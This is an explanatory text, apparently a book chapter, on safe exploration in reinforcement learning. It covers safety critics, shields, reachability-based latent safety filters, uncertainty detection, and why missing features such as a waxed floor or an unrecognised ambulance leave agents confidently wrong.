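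### Caution where the critic is unsure

A critic that exaggerates danger everywhere causes a different problem. The policy improves by following the slope of the critic's estimates towards safer actions, and there is hardly any slope if all the estimates are high. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds pessimism in proportion to the critic's uncertainty about a state and action, and doubles it where the predicted cost is above average. For the most uncertain cases, it also creates training targets by interpolating from similar cases that the critic predicts with confidence. Interpolating assumes, as SafeOpt does, that danger changes gradually, which isn't true at the edge of a staircase.

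On one navigation task, the error between the slopes of the estimated cost and the true slopes was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 0.10 for the selectively cautious critic. This is good evidence that selective caution gives the policy a more accurate picture of where the hazards are. Its effect on actual costs, measured by the average cost per episode, is less clear.

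| Task | Limit | No safety constraint | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-aware critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 5.36 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 9.50 | 5.57 | 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 10.30 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 8.19 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 21.82 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

The new critic met the limit on two of the six tasks. Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations, but their example for this figure is a comparison on CarButton1 with an agent that had no safety constraint. The conservative critic had a lower cost on that task, although it earned less reward. On most of the navigation tasks, the differences between the two critics are small compared with the variation in the results.

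### Starting from behaviour that is already safe

The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested that demonstrations might reduce the need for exploration. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, extend a related idea to try to remove unsafe visits from training altogether. A behaviour policy that already stays in the safe set collects all the data, and the algorithm learns a better policy from them. The behaviour policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it has to vary its actions enough to explore the safe region.

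An agent that never sees a failure has no evidence that anything is dangerous. Lim and colleagues point out that it may then wrongly treat untried actions as safe and overrate them. Their remedy is to tie the learned policy to the behaviour policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \tilde\pi_b(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(Q(s,a)/\tau\right)$$

$Q$ is the predicted return, $\tau$ sets how closely the new policy must follow the old one, and $\tilde\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy with a small probability added to every action so that no action has zero probability.

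Suppose the robot can turn away from the stairs or roll forward over the edge. The smoothed behaviour policy gives rolling forward a probability of 0.001. The robot has never tried it, and $Q$ wrongly assigns this action a return of 1, compared with 0.5 for turning away. With $\tau = 0.5$, the learned policy rolls forward about 0.3% of the time. With $\tau = 0.1$, it rolls forward about 13% of the time. The formula reduces the danger, but how much depends on $\tau$, which nobody can tune by watching for falls.

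The method also relies on someone supplying the safe behaviour policy. Lim and colleagues call the assumption that this policy stays in the safe set "primarily conceptual", and say they allow a small probability of unsafe visits in practice. They tested the method on two simple problems, FrozenLake and cart-pole. In FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares with holes in the ice, they knew where the holes were, so they could build one behaviour policy by giving every move into a hole zero probability. In cart-pole, they counted a tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe.

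The method learned well from hand-designed behaviour policies, but it did poorly on the cart-pole task with continuous forces when it had to infer the behaviour policy from recorded data. The results support the claim that an agent can improve on a safe but mediocre policy while staying in familiar situations. They are of little help in finding a safe policy for a robot in a house its designers haven't seen.

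### Accidents, capability and goals

All these methods try to reduce the number of accidents. Around the start of 2020, two AI alignment researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, debated online whether safe exploration should be defined that way. Hubinger objected to defining it as keeping an agent from accidental mistakes, because it isn't clear what counts as an accident. If an accident is any failure the engineers didn't intend, the definition covers most of AI safety. If it is a failure the agent itself didn't intend, then avoiding accidents is part of being good at pursuing a goal, which Hubinger considered a capability problem and hardly a safety problem.

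Hubinger concluded that the research needed a different description, not that it was useless. Within an episode, an agent may look around to find out which building it is in, and ordinary training already rewards this because it helps with the current task. Exploration across episodes gathers data for later training, often by making the agent do worse in the current episode, so designers have to encourage it deliberately. Hubinger proposed defining safe exploration as the attempt to make across-episode exploration less damaging.

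Shah replied that he had only been reporting how machine learning researchers use the term. He agreed that the definition doesn't suit very powerful systems, but thought it made good sense for current ones. People who train a self-driving car want it never to crash, even during training, and they can use their own knowledge of crashes to guide it. These are accidents from the engineer's point of view. He also argued that Hubinger's definition described the same research, and asked for a case that fit only one of the two definitions. Hubinger gave none, because he doubted that "accidental mistake" had a clear enough meaning.

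The exchange does settle that current methods aim to reduce harm over the whole of training, with engineers deciding what counts as harm. Neither participant disputed that this is useful.

It is unclear how much of the problem better learning alone would solve. Someone who had worked on Safety Gym suggested in the same discussion that, for now, learning from fewer trials probably also makes exploration safer. The experiments with critics fit this view, since many of the failures come early, when the critic has little data. But faster learning doesn't help with the first fall, which only prior knowledge can prevent.

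Capability also doesn't help if the agent has the wrong goal. Hubinger gave the example of an agent that has learned to look for a green arrow when its designers wanted it to find the end of a maze. It may explore larger mazes skilfully without checking whether they wanted it to find the arrow or the end. Similarly, if the landing robot's cost function counts falls but not scratched skirting boards, a more capable robot may just scratch them faster without using any of its cost budget.

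## Shields and safety filters that block actions

A safety critic learns from accidents which actions to veto, so it offers little protection before the first accident. When engineers know in advance which rule the agent must never break and roughly how the world responds to its actions, they can work out the vetoes before training and put them in a component called a shield. "Safety filter" is the broader term for any component that checks each action proposed by a learned policy or a human operator and replaces any that look unsafe with a fallback action.

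### A shield from a written rule

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a hot water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The agent learns to save energy within these limits.

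The engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". They also supply an abstraction, a coarse model that must allow everything the real tank can do. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which, each round, the environment picks any outcome the model allows and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the rule is ever broken. The algorithm finds every position from which the agent can keep from ever losing, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another such position.

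The tank's shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. It has to act this early because the valve, once opened, must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while none flows out. A tank at 94 litres might then reach 100.

A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing unsafe choices. In the second arrangement, the designer may penalise the agent for each blocked action, but the agent may still propose unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay on.

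In a driving simulation, a car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, whereas a shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the video game Seaquest, a shield made the agent's submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without affecting the agent's performance. These results show that a shield can prevent every violation with little harm to performance when it has good information, as in Seaquest, where the shield got its inputs directly from the simulator.

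The guarantee depends on the model. If higher water pressure raised the inflow to 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres in three seconds and flood the room. The proof doesn't cover this case, because any outcome the model rules out counts as a win for the agent. This convention is reasonable for a proof about worlds that fit the model, but it means the shield permits every action once such an outcome has shown the model to be wrong.

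### States that are already lost

Control theorists use a similar method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, for robots and vehicles. It counts a state as unsafe if every course of action from it ends in failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has yanked an open bag of sweets up by its closed end. No sweets have left the bag yet, but they will spill however the robot moves next.

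The method starts from a margin function $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the state $z$ is a failure and positive otherwise. For the landing robot, it could be the distance in metres to the edge of the stairs. The safety value $V(z)$ is then, roughly, the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it does everything it can to stay safe. A negative value means that the state is lost. Learning algorithms use the equation

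$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

where $a$ is an action and $z'$ is the state it leads to. The maximum picks the action with the best prospects. The minimum takes whichever is worse, the present margin or those prospects, so a failure further ahead lowers the value now. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, which mixes in a little of the present margin and ensures that repeated updates settle on a single answer.

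Suppose the robot is rolling towards the stairs too fast to turn. With the brakes fully on, it will travel another 0.4 metres in the next step, then 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so it needs 1 metre to stop. It is 0.8 metres from the edge. Braking is its best action, and takes it to 0.4 metres from the edge, then 0.1, then over. If the margin stays at −0.1 after the fall, the values follow by working backwards:

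| Position | Margin $\ell$ | Value with $\gamma = 1$ | Value with $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the edge | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 m before the edge | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.08 |
| 0.4 m before the edge | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 m before the edge | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.05 |

The −0.08, for instance, is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.1). Without discounting, every value is negative, so at 0.8 metres the robot is already too close to the edge to stop in time. If it had started braking 1.1 metres away, it would have stopped with 0.1 metres to spare, and its value would be 0.1.

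With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value at 0.8 metres is positive even though the fall is inevitable, because the large present margin outweighs a failure three steps away. The discount factor therefore has to be very close to 1. At 0.9999, the value is −0.0998. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) raises the discount factor from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training on its robot arm tasks.

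To use $V$ as a filter, the robot predicts the state each proposed action would lead to. If $V$ at that state is above a small positive threshold, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest safety value, which here means braking.

### Learning the value from camera images

A margin function for spilled sweets and equations for how a soft bag moves are both hard to write down. Nakamura and colleagues learn both from recorded data, and call the result a latent safety filter. A world model compresses camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers, and predicts how each action will change it. People label the recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier trained on those labels supplies $\ell$. A reinforcement learning algorithm then learns $V$ and a fallback policy by practising inside the model. This stage requires no new failures on the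 real robot, but the recordings must already include some.

The first test of the method used a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Working from images, the fallback policy kept the car safe in 240 of the 250 cases where the starting point made this possible. A version that knew the car's true position and dynamics did so in 246.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, the red blocks had fallen by step 28, but the filter had classified the state as unrecoverable at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The researchers also compared the filter with the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, trained in the same world model, over 50 starting positions.

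| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 28% and 20% is only four runs. The critic's sensitivity to its threshold is clearer, since halving the threshold left the robot unable to finish most runs and made it only slightly safer.

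For a test on a real robot arm, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs with an open bag of Skittles, including 150 in which the robot spilled some. A poor lifting policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 lifts. With the filter, it spilled some in 4, and in 3 of those it dropped only one. The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags in new colours, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the image encoder represented these bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the model had no data on how a stiffer bag moves.

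Later work addresses some practical drawbacks. The original filter switches abruptly between the task policy and the fallback, which can disrupt the task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) makes smoother corrections and reports twice the success rate of switching methods. The original filter also needs a new value function for each new kind of failure, whereas *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify one with an image while the robot is running. The filter still protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, as the M&M's example showed, and this limit is harder to overcome.

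### A car that jumps out of danger

Seo and colleagues show that a world model can make badly wrong predictions when its training data leaves out a hazard. Their simulated car had to avoid a circle and a rectangle, but the training data included no runs into the rectangle. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into the rectangle, the predicted car jumped out and reappeared somewhere safe. The model had learned to produce states like those in its data, none of which showed a car inside the rectangle.

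If the model fails to predict a crash, the safety value can be wrong. Suppose the predicted margins along a route are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, but the last should be a crash. The safety value is the smallest margin, 0.1, which is positive, so the filter lets the car proceed. The same error can also hide a danger that the model predicts correctly. Because the value equation takes the best available action, one false escape route is enough to make a state look safe when a crash is unavoidable.

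### Treating disagreement as failure

Seo and colleagues' remedy, UNISafe, treats a transition as a failure if the model's prediction for it is unreliable. They train an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each network gives a mean and a spread, and UNISafe calculates

$$u = H(\text{pooled predictions}) - \text{average } H(\text{single prediction})$$

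where $H$ measures how spread out a prediction is. If every network predicts that a falling block could land anywhere within the same 10 centimetres, pooling the predictions adds no spread and $u$ is zero. That is aleatoric uncertainty, which the networks agree about. If each network confidently predicts a different spot, the pooled prediction is much wider than any single one and $u$ is large, which indicates epistemic uncertainty.

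The algorithm then changes the margin to

$$\tilde\ell = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\right\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ a positive scaling factor. Whenever $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the margin is negative, just as for a crash. The value equation does the rest, and the robot also avoids states from which it could not help entering unfamiliar territory.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold $\epsilon$ from recorded runs that the networks haven't trained on. For a task with wooden blocks, Seo and colleagues used 100 such runs. For each run, they found the level of disagreement that 95% of its transitions stayed within, then set $\epsilon$ to the 96th smallest of these 100 numbers. There is then at least a 95% chance that, in a new run of the same kind, at least 95% of the transitions fall within the threshold.

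This guarantee limits false alarms but not the number of dangerous transitions the filter misses, because there are no examples of the unfamiliar ones to calibrate on.

### What to check for novelty

A simpler approach would be to measure how closely the predicted state resembles anything in the training data. Seo and colleagues compared several such measures on the car. They trained the world model on 1,000 safe runs that never entered the failure region, so the filter had to detect the whole region by its unfamiliarity. In the table, "density" estimates how common something was in the training data.

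| What the filter checks | Safe states judged safe | Unsafe states judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the predicted latent state alone | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Density of latent state and action together | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Ensemble disagreement (UNISafe) | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Ensemble disagreement, threshold 0.3 higher | 0.98 | 0.43 |

The last column is the true negative rate. (An appendix describes the low score for the predicted state alone as false alarms about safe states. But raising the threshold for disagreement should mean fewer alarms, and it lowers this same rate, so the rate must count the unsafe states that the filter caught.)

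Checking the predicted state alone missed 44% of the unsafe states. After the false jump, the car is in an ordinary place that the training data cover well. Only the jump is unusual, and detecting it requires looking at where the car was and what it did. The threshold also matters, since raising it by 0.3 made the filter miss more than half of the unsafe states (last row).

### Results with blocks

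In the block task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 recorded runs, both safe and unsafe, then tested each filter from 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
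| Latent safety filter | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| UNISafe | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |
| UNISafe without separating out randomness | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate and had the highest success rate, but it also replaced over a third of the robot's actions, and unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%. The variant in the last row had slightly fewer failures but left 28% of runs unfinished, because it also avoided transitions that were merely random. A filter can lower the failure rate by keeping the robot from moving, so the failure rate means little without the share of unfinished runs.

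UNISafe disrupted the task more with a different task policy, which was trained to imitate recorded safe runs. It cut this policy's failure rate from 0.44 to 0.15, but unfinished runs rose from 4% to 28%. The plain filter raised the failure rate to 0.51. A filter with an inaccurate model can replace a harmless action with a dangerous one.

The researchers also replayed 50 recorded runs in which a real robot arm had collapsed a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the plain filter and in 8% with UNISafe. Because all the original runs were failures, this test doesn't show how often either filter blocks good actions.

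UNISafe helps most when the data contain little information about the danger. In another test with the car, Seo and colleagues started with 1,000 runs by an expert driver that never hit the obstacle, then added varying numbers of random runs, some of which hit it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates in the novelty table, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Random runs added | Latent safety filter | UNISafe |
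|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The plain filter did no better than guessing with no random runs, but with 500, UNISafe no longer had an advantage over it. Avoiding unfamiliar situations is therefore a good substitute for accident data, provided the accidents happen in unfamiliar situations.

### Dangers that look familiar

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the model can be wrong about transitions that count as familiar. Cao and Bansal (2026) show this in *When World Models Lie*. They trained filters for a simulated car on normal runs, then added a slippery patch on which it moved 1.5 times as fast. When the car entered the patch, the networks in the ensemble agreed on a wrong prediction, as the five braking models did. Their disagreement hardly changed and stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

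A filter that reads only the latent state and the action must produce the same output for a given action in any two states of the world that share a latent state. If the action is safe in one and dangerous in the other, the filter is wrong about one of them. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives a short proof of this limit. It also applies to an ensemble that reads the latent state, as in the earlier example of an encoder that discards the sheen of a wet floor. UNISafe can flag an unfamiliar transition only if its latent representation differs from those of familiar transitions.

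Cao and Bansal check each prediction against what the robot observes next. Their filter uses recent prediction errors to set a radius around the next predicted state, and acts on the lowest safety value within that radius. When the car reached the slippery patch, the errors jumped and the filter steered it away from the obstacle in time. Results were more mixed for a simulated robot arm whose model no longer matched its conditions. UNISafe had the fewest failures there but often stalled, while Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate.

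This approach works only if a harmless error comes before the harmful one. The slippery patch caused a harmless error first, because the car sped up before it reached the obstacle. A robot whose model omits the drop at the top of the stairs may predict every step correctly until it rolls over the edge. The error is also measured as the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the new image, so a change that the encoder discards produces no error.

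## Why a missing feature makes an agent confidently wrong

A self-driving car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles meets an ambulance on a real road. The car describes other vehicles by features such as size and colour, so it represents the ambulance as a large white car and drives on when it should pull over. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* and write that the car "will confidently keep driving". The car's data justify that confidence, because it has passed thousands of large white cars and driving on was right every time. More practice in the same simulator can't help, because the policy receives identical input for the ambulance and the ordinary car and so can't respond to them differently.

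### State aliasing and blind spots

The ambulance and the ordinary car are an example of state aliasing, in which two different states $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same description, $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$, where $\phi(s)$ is the agent's description of state $s$. Much aliasing is harmless. For example, the landing robot should treat a landing with a red rug like one with a blue rug. Aliasing becomes dangerous when the two states require different actions.

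In a longer paper, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, define this danger formally. They assume an oracle, a person or better-informed system that can see the true state. The oracle's judgement $A(s,a)$ is 1 if action $a$ is unacceptable in state $s$, and 0 if it is acceptable. An observation $o$ is a blind spot of the policy $\pi$ if

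$$\text{there is a state } s \text{ with } \phi(s) = o \text{ and } A(s, \pi(o)) = 1$$

One bad case is enough to make an observation a blind spot, however rare that case is. Whether an observation is a blind spot also depends on the policy. If the car pulled over for every large white vehicle, and this was acceptable, the observation would no longer be a blind spot, although the car still couldn't recognise an ambulance.

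Under this definition, a single unacceptable outcome proves that an observation is a blind spot, but even a thousand acceptable outcomes don't prove that it isn't, because an untested state with the same description could still lead to an unacceptable one.

Aliasing can also distort the agent's estimates for places it can tell apart. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) gives an example with two doors, one leading to a treasure and the other to a tiger. The agent can distinguish the doors, but both rooms are dark and look the same from inside. The treasure room gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the tiger room gives none. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy of always going in has the following values.

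| Where the agent is | True value | Value from one-step learning |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 5 | 5 |
| In front of the treasure door | 9 | 4.5 |
| In front of the tiger door | 0 | 4.5 |

One-step learning sets each door's value to 0.9 times the value of the next observation. Both doors lead to the observation "dark room", which has a value of 5, so both get 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the agent has no reason to prefer the door that leads to the treasure.

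*Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2011) describes a similar failure in which a good state and a bad state both appear blue. Their average reward is higher than the alternatives', so an agent using Q-learning, a standard one-step method, enters a blue state every time. An evolutionary algorithm instead scores whole policies by their total reward. Some of the policies it tried entered the bad state and scored poorly, which allowed it to find policies that enter only the good one.

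### Three faults that need different repairs

An agent such as the landing robot can underestimate a danger because its intervals are wrong, because it has met something unfamiliar, or because its description lacks a feature.

| Fault | Example | Does the danger look unusual to the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong interval | It predicts its braking distance at 2 m/s from runs at up to 1 m/s, and the interval is too narrow | Yes, 2 m/s is far from any speed it has tested |
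| Unfamiliar observation | Its camera shows a glass floor for the first time | Yes, if its features record how the floor looks |
| Missing feature | Someone has waxed the floor, and it records only its speed | No |

A better $\beta$ or length-scale, or careful tests at higher speeds, can correct a wrong interval, and a novelty detector such as UNISafe can catch an unfamiliar observation. But when a feature is missing, the robot's observation of a dangerous case can be identical to that of a case it has tested a hundred times.

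The same object can cause different faults in different agents. A stiff bag of sweets is an unfamiliar observation for an encoder that represents stiffness. Stiffness is a missing feature for an encoder that places the bag among the soft ones, as Nakamura and colleagues suspect theirs did.

### A hundred good measurements

The robot rolls towards the stairs at 2 m/s and brakes 2 metres from the edge. On an ordinary floor it slows at 2 m/s², so it stops after 1 metre with 1 metre to spare. It does this 100 times and measures the spare distance with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The mean is 1 metre and the standard error is $0.1/\sqrt{100} = 0.01$ metres. With $\beta = 3$, the lower bound is 0.97 metres, far above the safety threshold of 0.

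Then someone waxes the floor, and the brakes slow the robot at only 0.5 m/s². It now needs 4 metres to stop, so the true value is −2. Its speed and braking point are the same as before, so its lower bound is still 0.97.

More stops on the ordinary floor make the gap worse, measured in standard errors.

| Stops on the ordinary floor | Standard error | Lower bound with $\beta = 3$ | $\beta$ needed to reach −2 |
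|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 60 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 3,000 |

The more rigorous formula that Fiedler and colleagues recommend doesn't help much. With a norm bound of 10 and $\delta = 0.01$, it gives a $\beta$ of about 14.3 after 100 stops, and the lower bound is still 0.86. The interval is a good estimate of where the robot stops on an ordinary floor.

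### Three hundred safe encounters

Even thorough testing can miss a waxed floor or an ambulance. If one in every 1,000 large white vehicles the car meets is an ambulance on call, the chance of meeting 300 of these vehicles without an ambulance on call among them is $0.999^{300}$, or about 74%. The car would need to meet about 3,000 large white vehicles for a 95% chance of meeting at least one.

After 300 clean encounters, a statistician can still put an upper limit on the risk. The 95% limit is the risk $p$ at which a run of 300 clean encounters would happen only 5% of the time:

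$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{so } p \approx 0.01$$

The true average risk is 0.1%, so the 1% limit is correct and even cautious. But for an ambulance, the risk of doing the wrong thing is 100%.

Even knowing the average risk exactly wouldn't solve the problem. If the car correctly estimates the risk at 0.1%, about 100 of its next 100,000 encounters will still go wrong, all of them with ambulances. Driving on isn't obviously irrational, either. If the penalty is 1 for a needless stop and $C$ for failing to stop for an ambulance, the average penalty per encounter is 0.999 for always stopping and $0.001C$ for always driving on. Always stopping is better only if $C$ is more than 999. An agent that can recognize ambulances avoids both penalties, but a car that can't will incur at least one of these penalties however cautious it is.

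### Right on average, wrong in the case that matters

Statisticians distinguish between being right on average and being right for a given kind of case. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated classifier that puts a group of people's cancer risk at 60%. The actual rate could be 100% for half of the group and 20% for the other half, so the estimate would be wrong for everyone. They call this error grouping loss. In their example, a classifier can make this error in every case while being perfectly calibrated and reaching the best possible accuracy.

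*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model can ignore part of its input and stay calibrated, because calibration only requires it to give the average outcome over all inputs that it treats alike. For example, a prediction of 50% heads may mean that the coin is fair, or that the model can't distinguish coins biased towards heads from coins biased towards tails.

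Squared grouping loss is the variance of the true risk among cases with the same score. For the ambulance it is $0.001 \times 0.999$, or about 0.001, so even a direct measurement would look reassuring when the hazard is rare. The agent also can't measure it fully. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound by dividing cases into regions by their features and comparing the outcomes, but this can't separate cases with identical features. If no sensor records the difference, the standard decomposition counts the error as irreducible randomness, not grouping loss.

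Intervals have the same problem. The 90% conformal interval could be wrong on every wet floor and still meet its guarantee. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 95% coverage in every individual case with intervals of useful width, except at particular feature values that recur with positive probability.

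A weaker guarantee would be 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the cases. A simple method achieves this by giving everyone intervals with a failure rate of $0.05\delta$, which means 99.5% intervals when $\delta$ is 10%. Barber and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can do essentially better, even for groups that the features identify.

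For a hazard present in one case in 1,000, the simple method needs 99.995% intervals. At that level, offline conformal prediction needs at least 19,999 cases with known outcomes before it can give a finite interval. About 20 of those cases would contain the hazard, so the landing robot would fall down the stairs about 20 times while collecting the data.

### Why the usual protections fail

Pessimism doesn't help on the waxed floor because the robot's model allows only spare distances close to 1 metre, and even the shortest of these would be safe.

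Ensembles fail because all their networks lack the same feature, and disagreement between networks can be a poor guide to error even when the information is partly available. Johnson and colleagues trained networks to predict how people label ambiguous pictures. In a harder version of the task, they added extra classes and scrambled the pixels in the middle of each picture. The actual squared error of an ensemble of eight networks almost tripled, from 0.053 to 0.148, but the usual warning signs did not change. The error estimated from disagreement stayed at 0.014, and the ordinary calibration error stayed at 0.03.

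Novelty detectors, too, can use only the features they have. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its features could be used to identify pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. Given one picture of a dog and one of a familiar kind, a standard distance measure rated the dog as less familiar only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network hadn't learned the features that separate dogs from cats because its training task didn't require them.

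In a further test with larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the networks' features, using labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Even with labelled examples of both, which no detector has in practice, the classifier couldn't fully separate the two kinds on difficult picture sets. A more flexible classifier might have done somewhat better, but it couldn't have recovered information that the features didn't contain.

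More data of the same kind reduces the agent's epistemic uncertainty without adding the missing feature. Li and colleagues note that with unlimited familiar data, a model becomes certain of its parameters and has almost no epistemic uncertainty about any input. In their experiment with pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, a model that tracked this uncertainty became worse at spotting unfamiliar pictures as its training set grew, and its performance approached that of a model that didn't track it. These are image classifiers rather than exploring agents, but the same calculation makes $\sigma$ shrink after each of the robot's stops.

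### How caution can hide the evidence

An agent can detect a danger that depends on a missing feature when the same action leads to different results. Cautious exploration starts with actions whose results hardly differ, so the agent sees little sign of the danger. The robot's stopping distances on the two floors are an example.

| Speed | Ordinary floor | Waxed floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
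| 0.3 m/s | 2 cm | 9 cm | 7 cm |
| 1 m/s | 25 cm | 1 m | 75 cm |
| 2 m/s | 1 m | 4 m | 3 m |

At 0.3 m/s, the difference between waxed and ordinary floors is smaller than the sensor's typical error of 10 cm, so a slow test on a waxed floor looks like a slightly noisy test on an ordinary one. A robot that stayed at that speed would be safe on both floors. But methods like SafeOpt let the robot go faster after a record of safe tests. If the later tests all happen on ordinary floors, the robot may reach 2 m/s without any sign that wax matters.

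Recorded data can hide a danger that human operators were careful to avoid. Suppose operators drive the robot fast on ordinary floors and slowly on waxed ones, so every recorded fast run ends safely. If the recordings don't show which floors were waxed, two explanations fit them equally well. Either fast driving is safe everywhere and the operators sometimes slowed down for no particular reason, or it is safe only on ordinary floors and the operators could see the wax. A robot that learns to drive fast everywhere will be fine if the first explanation is true, but if the second is true, it will slide on the wax and fall down the stairs.

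Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, call this delphic uncertainty and distinguish it from epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It is the variation in a policy's estimated value across all the worlds that would have produced the same recordings. It remains even with unlimited data and no randomness, because any further recordings would fit all of those worlds too.

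One method trains several models, each with its own hidden variable, and lowers the value of actions on which the models disagree. This reportedly improved learning from a sepsis treatment benchmark and from real health records. The designers don't need to know what the hidden variable is, but they have to allow for one, and at least some of the models have to describe a world in which the danger exists.

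### When the agent can detect the gap

The argument so far assumes that nothing the agent observes differs between the safe and the dangerous case. Often something does.

An agent may be able to infer the hidden feature from earlier observations. A car that can't recognise an ambulance might still register that the vehicles ahead have all just pulled over. If the robot has just made a gentle stop on the waxed floor, and its sensors are precise enough, it can infer from the extra stopping distance that its brakes are working badly. Both agents need a memory, because the current observation alone is ambiguous. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes two early approaches, both from about 1991 to 1992. One identified aliased states and avoided them, and the other built a short-term memory to tell them apart. Both looked for aliasing by checking the sign of the corrections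 to the agent's value estimates, since good and bad outcomes in states that look alike push the estimate in opposite directions.

Conflicting value estimates can also reveal aliasing. In the example with the tiger, one-step learning values both doors at 4.5, but an agent that averaged the total rewards it received after each door would value them at 9 and 0. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) uses this gap as a test for aliasing. It compares value estimates that differ in how much they rely on the next observation, which a parameter $\lambda$ controls. In a small maze, the gap was zero when the agent's observations were complete, and grew as the researchers made them more ambiguous. The test works if the gap is non-zero for at least one policy, so an agent may have to try more than one policy to find it.

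Johnson and colleagues use pairs of outcomes from the same case to detect when a model is missing information. Seeing a fair coin land heads once doesn't change the odds for its next toss. But if half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, and you don't know which kind you have, seeing one toss lets you predict the next. So if a model predicts the second outcome better after seeing the first, it must have been missing something about the case.

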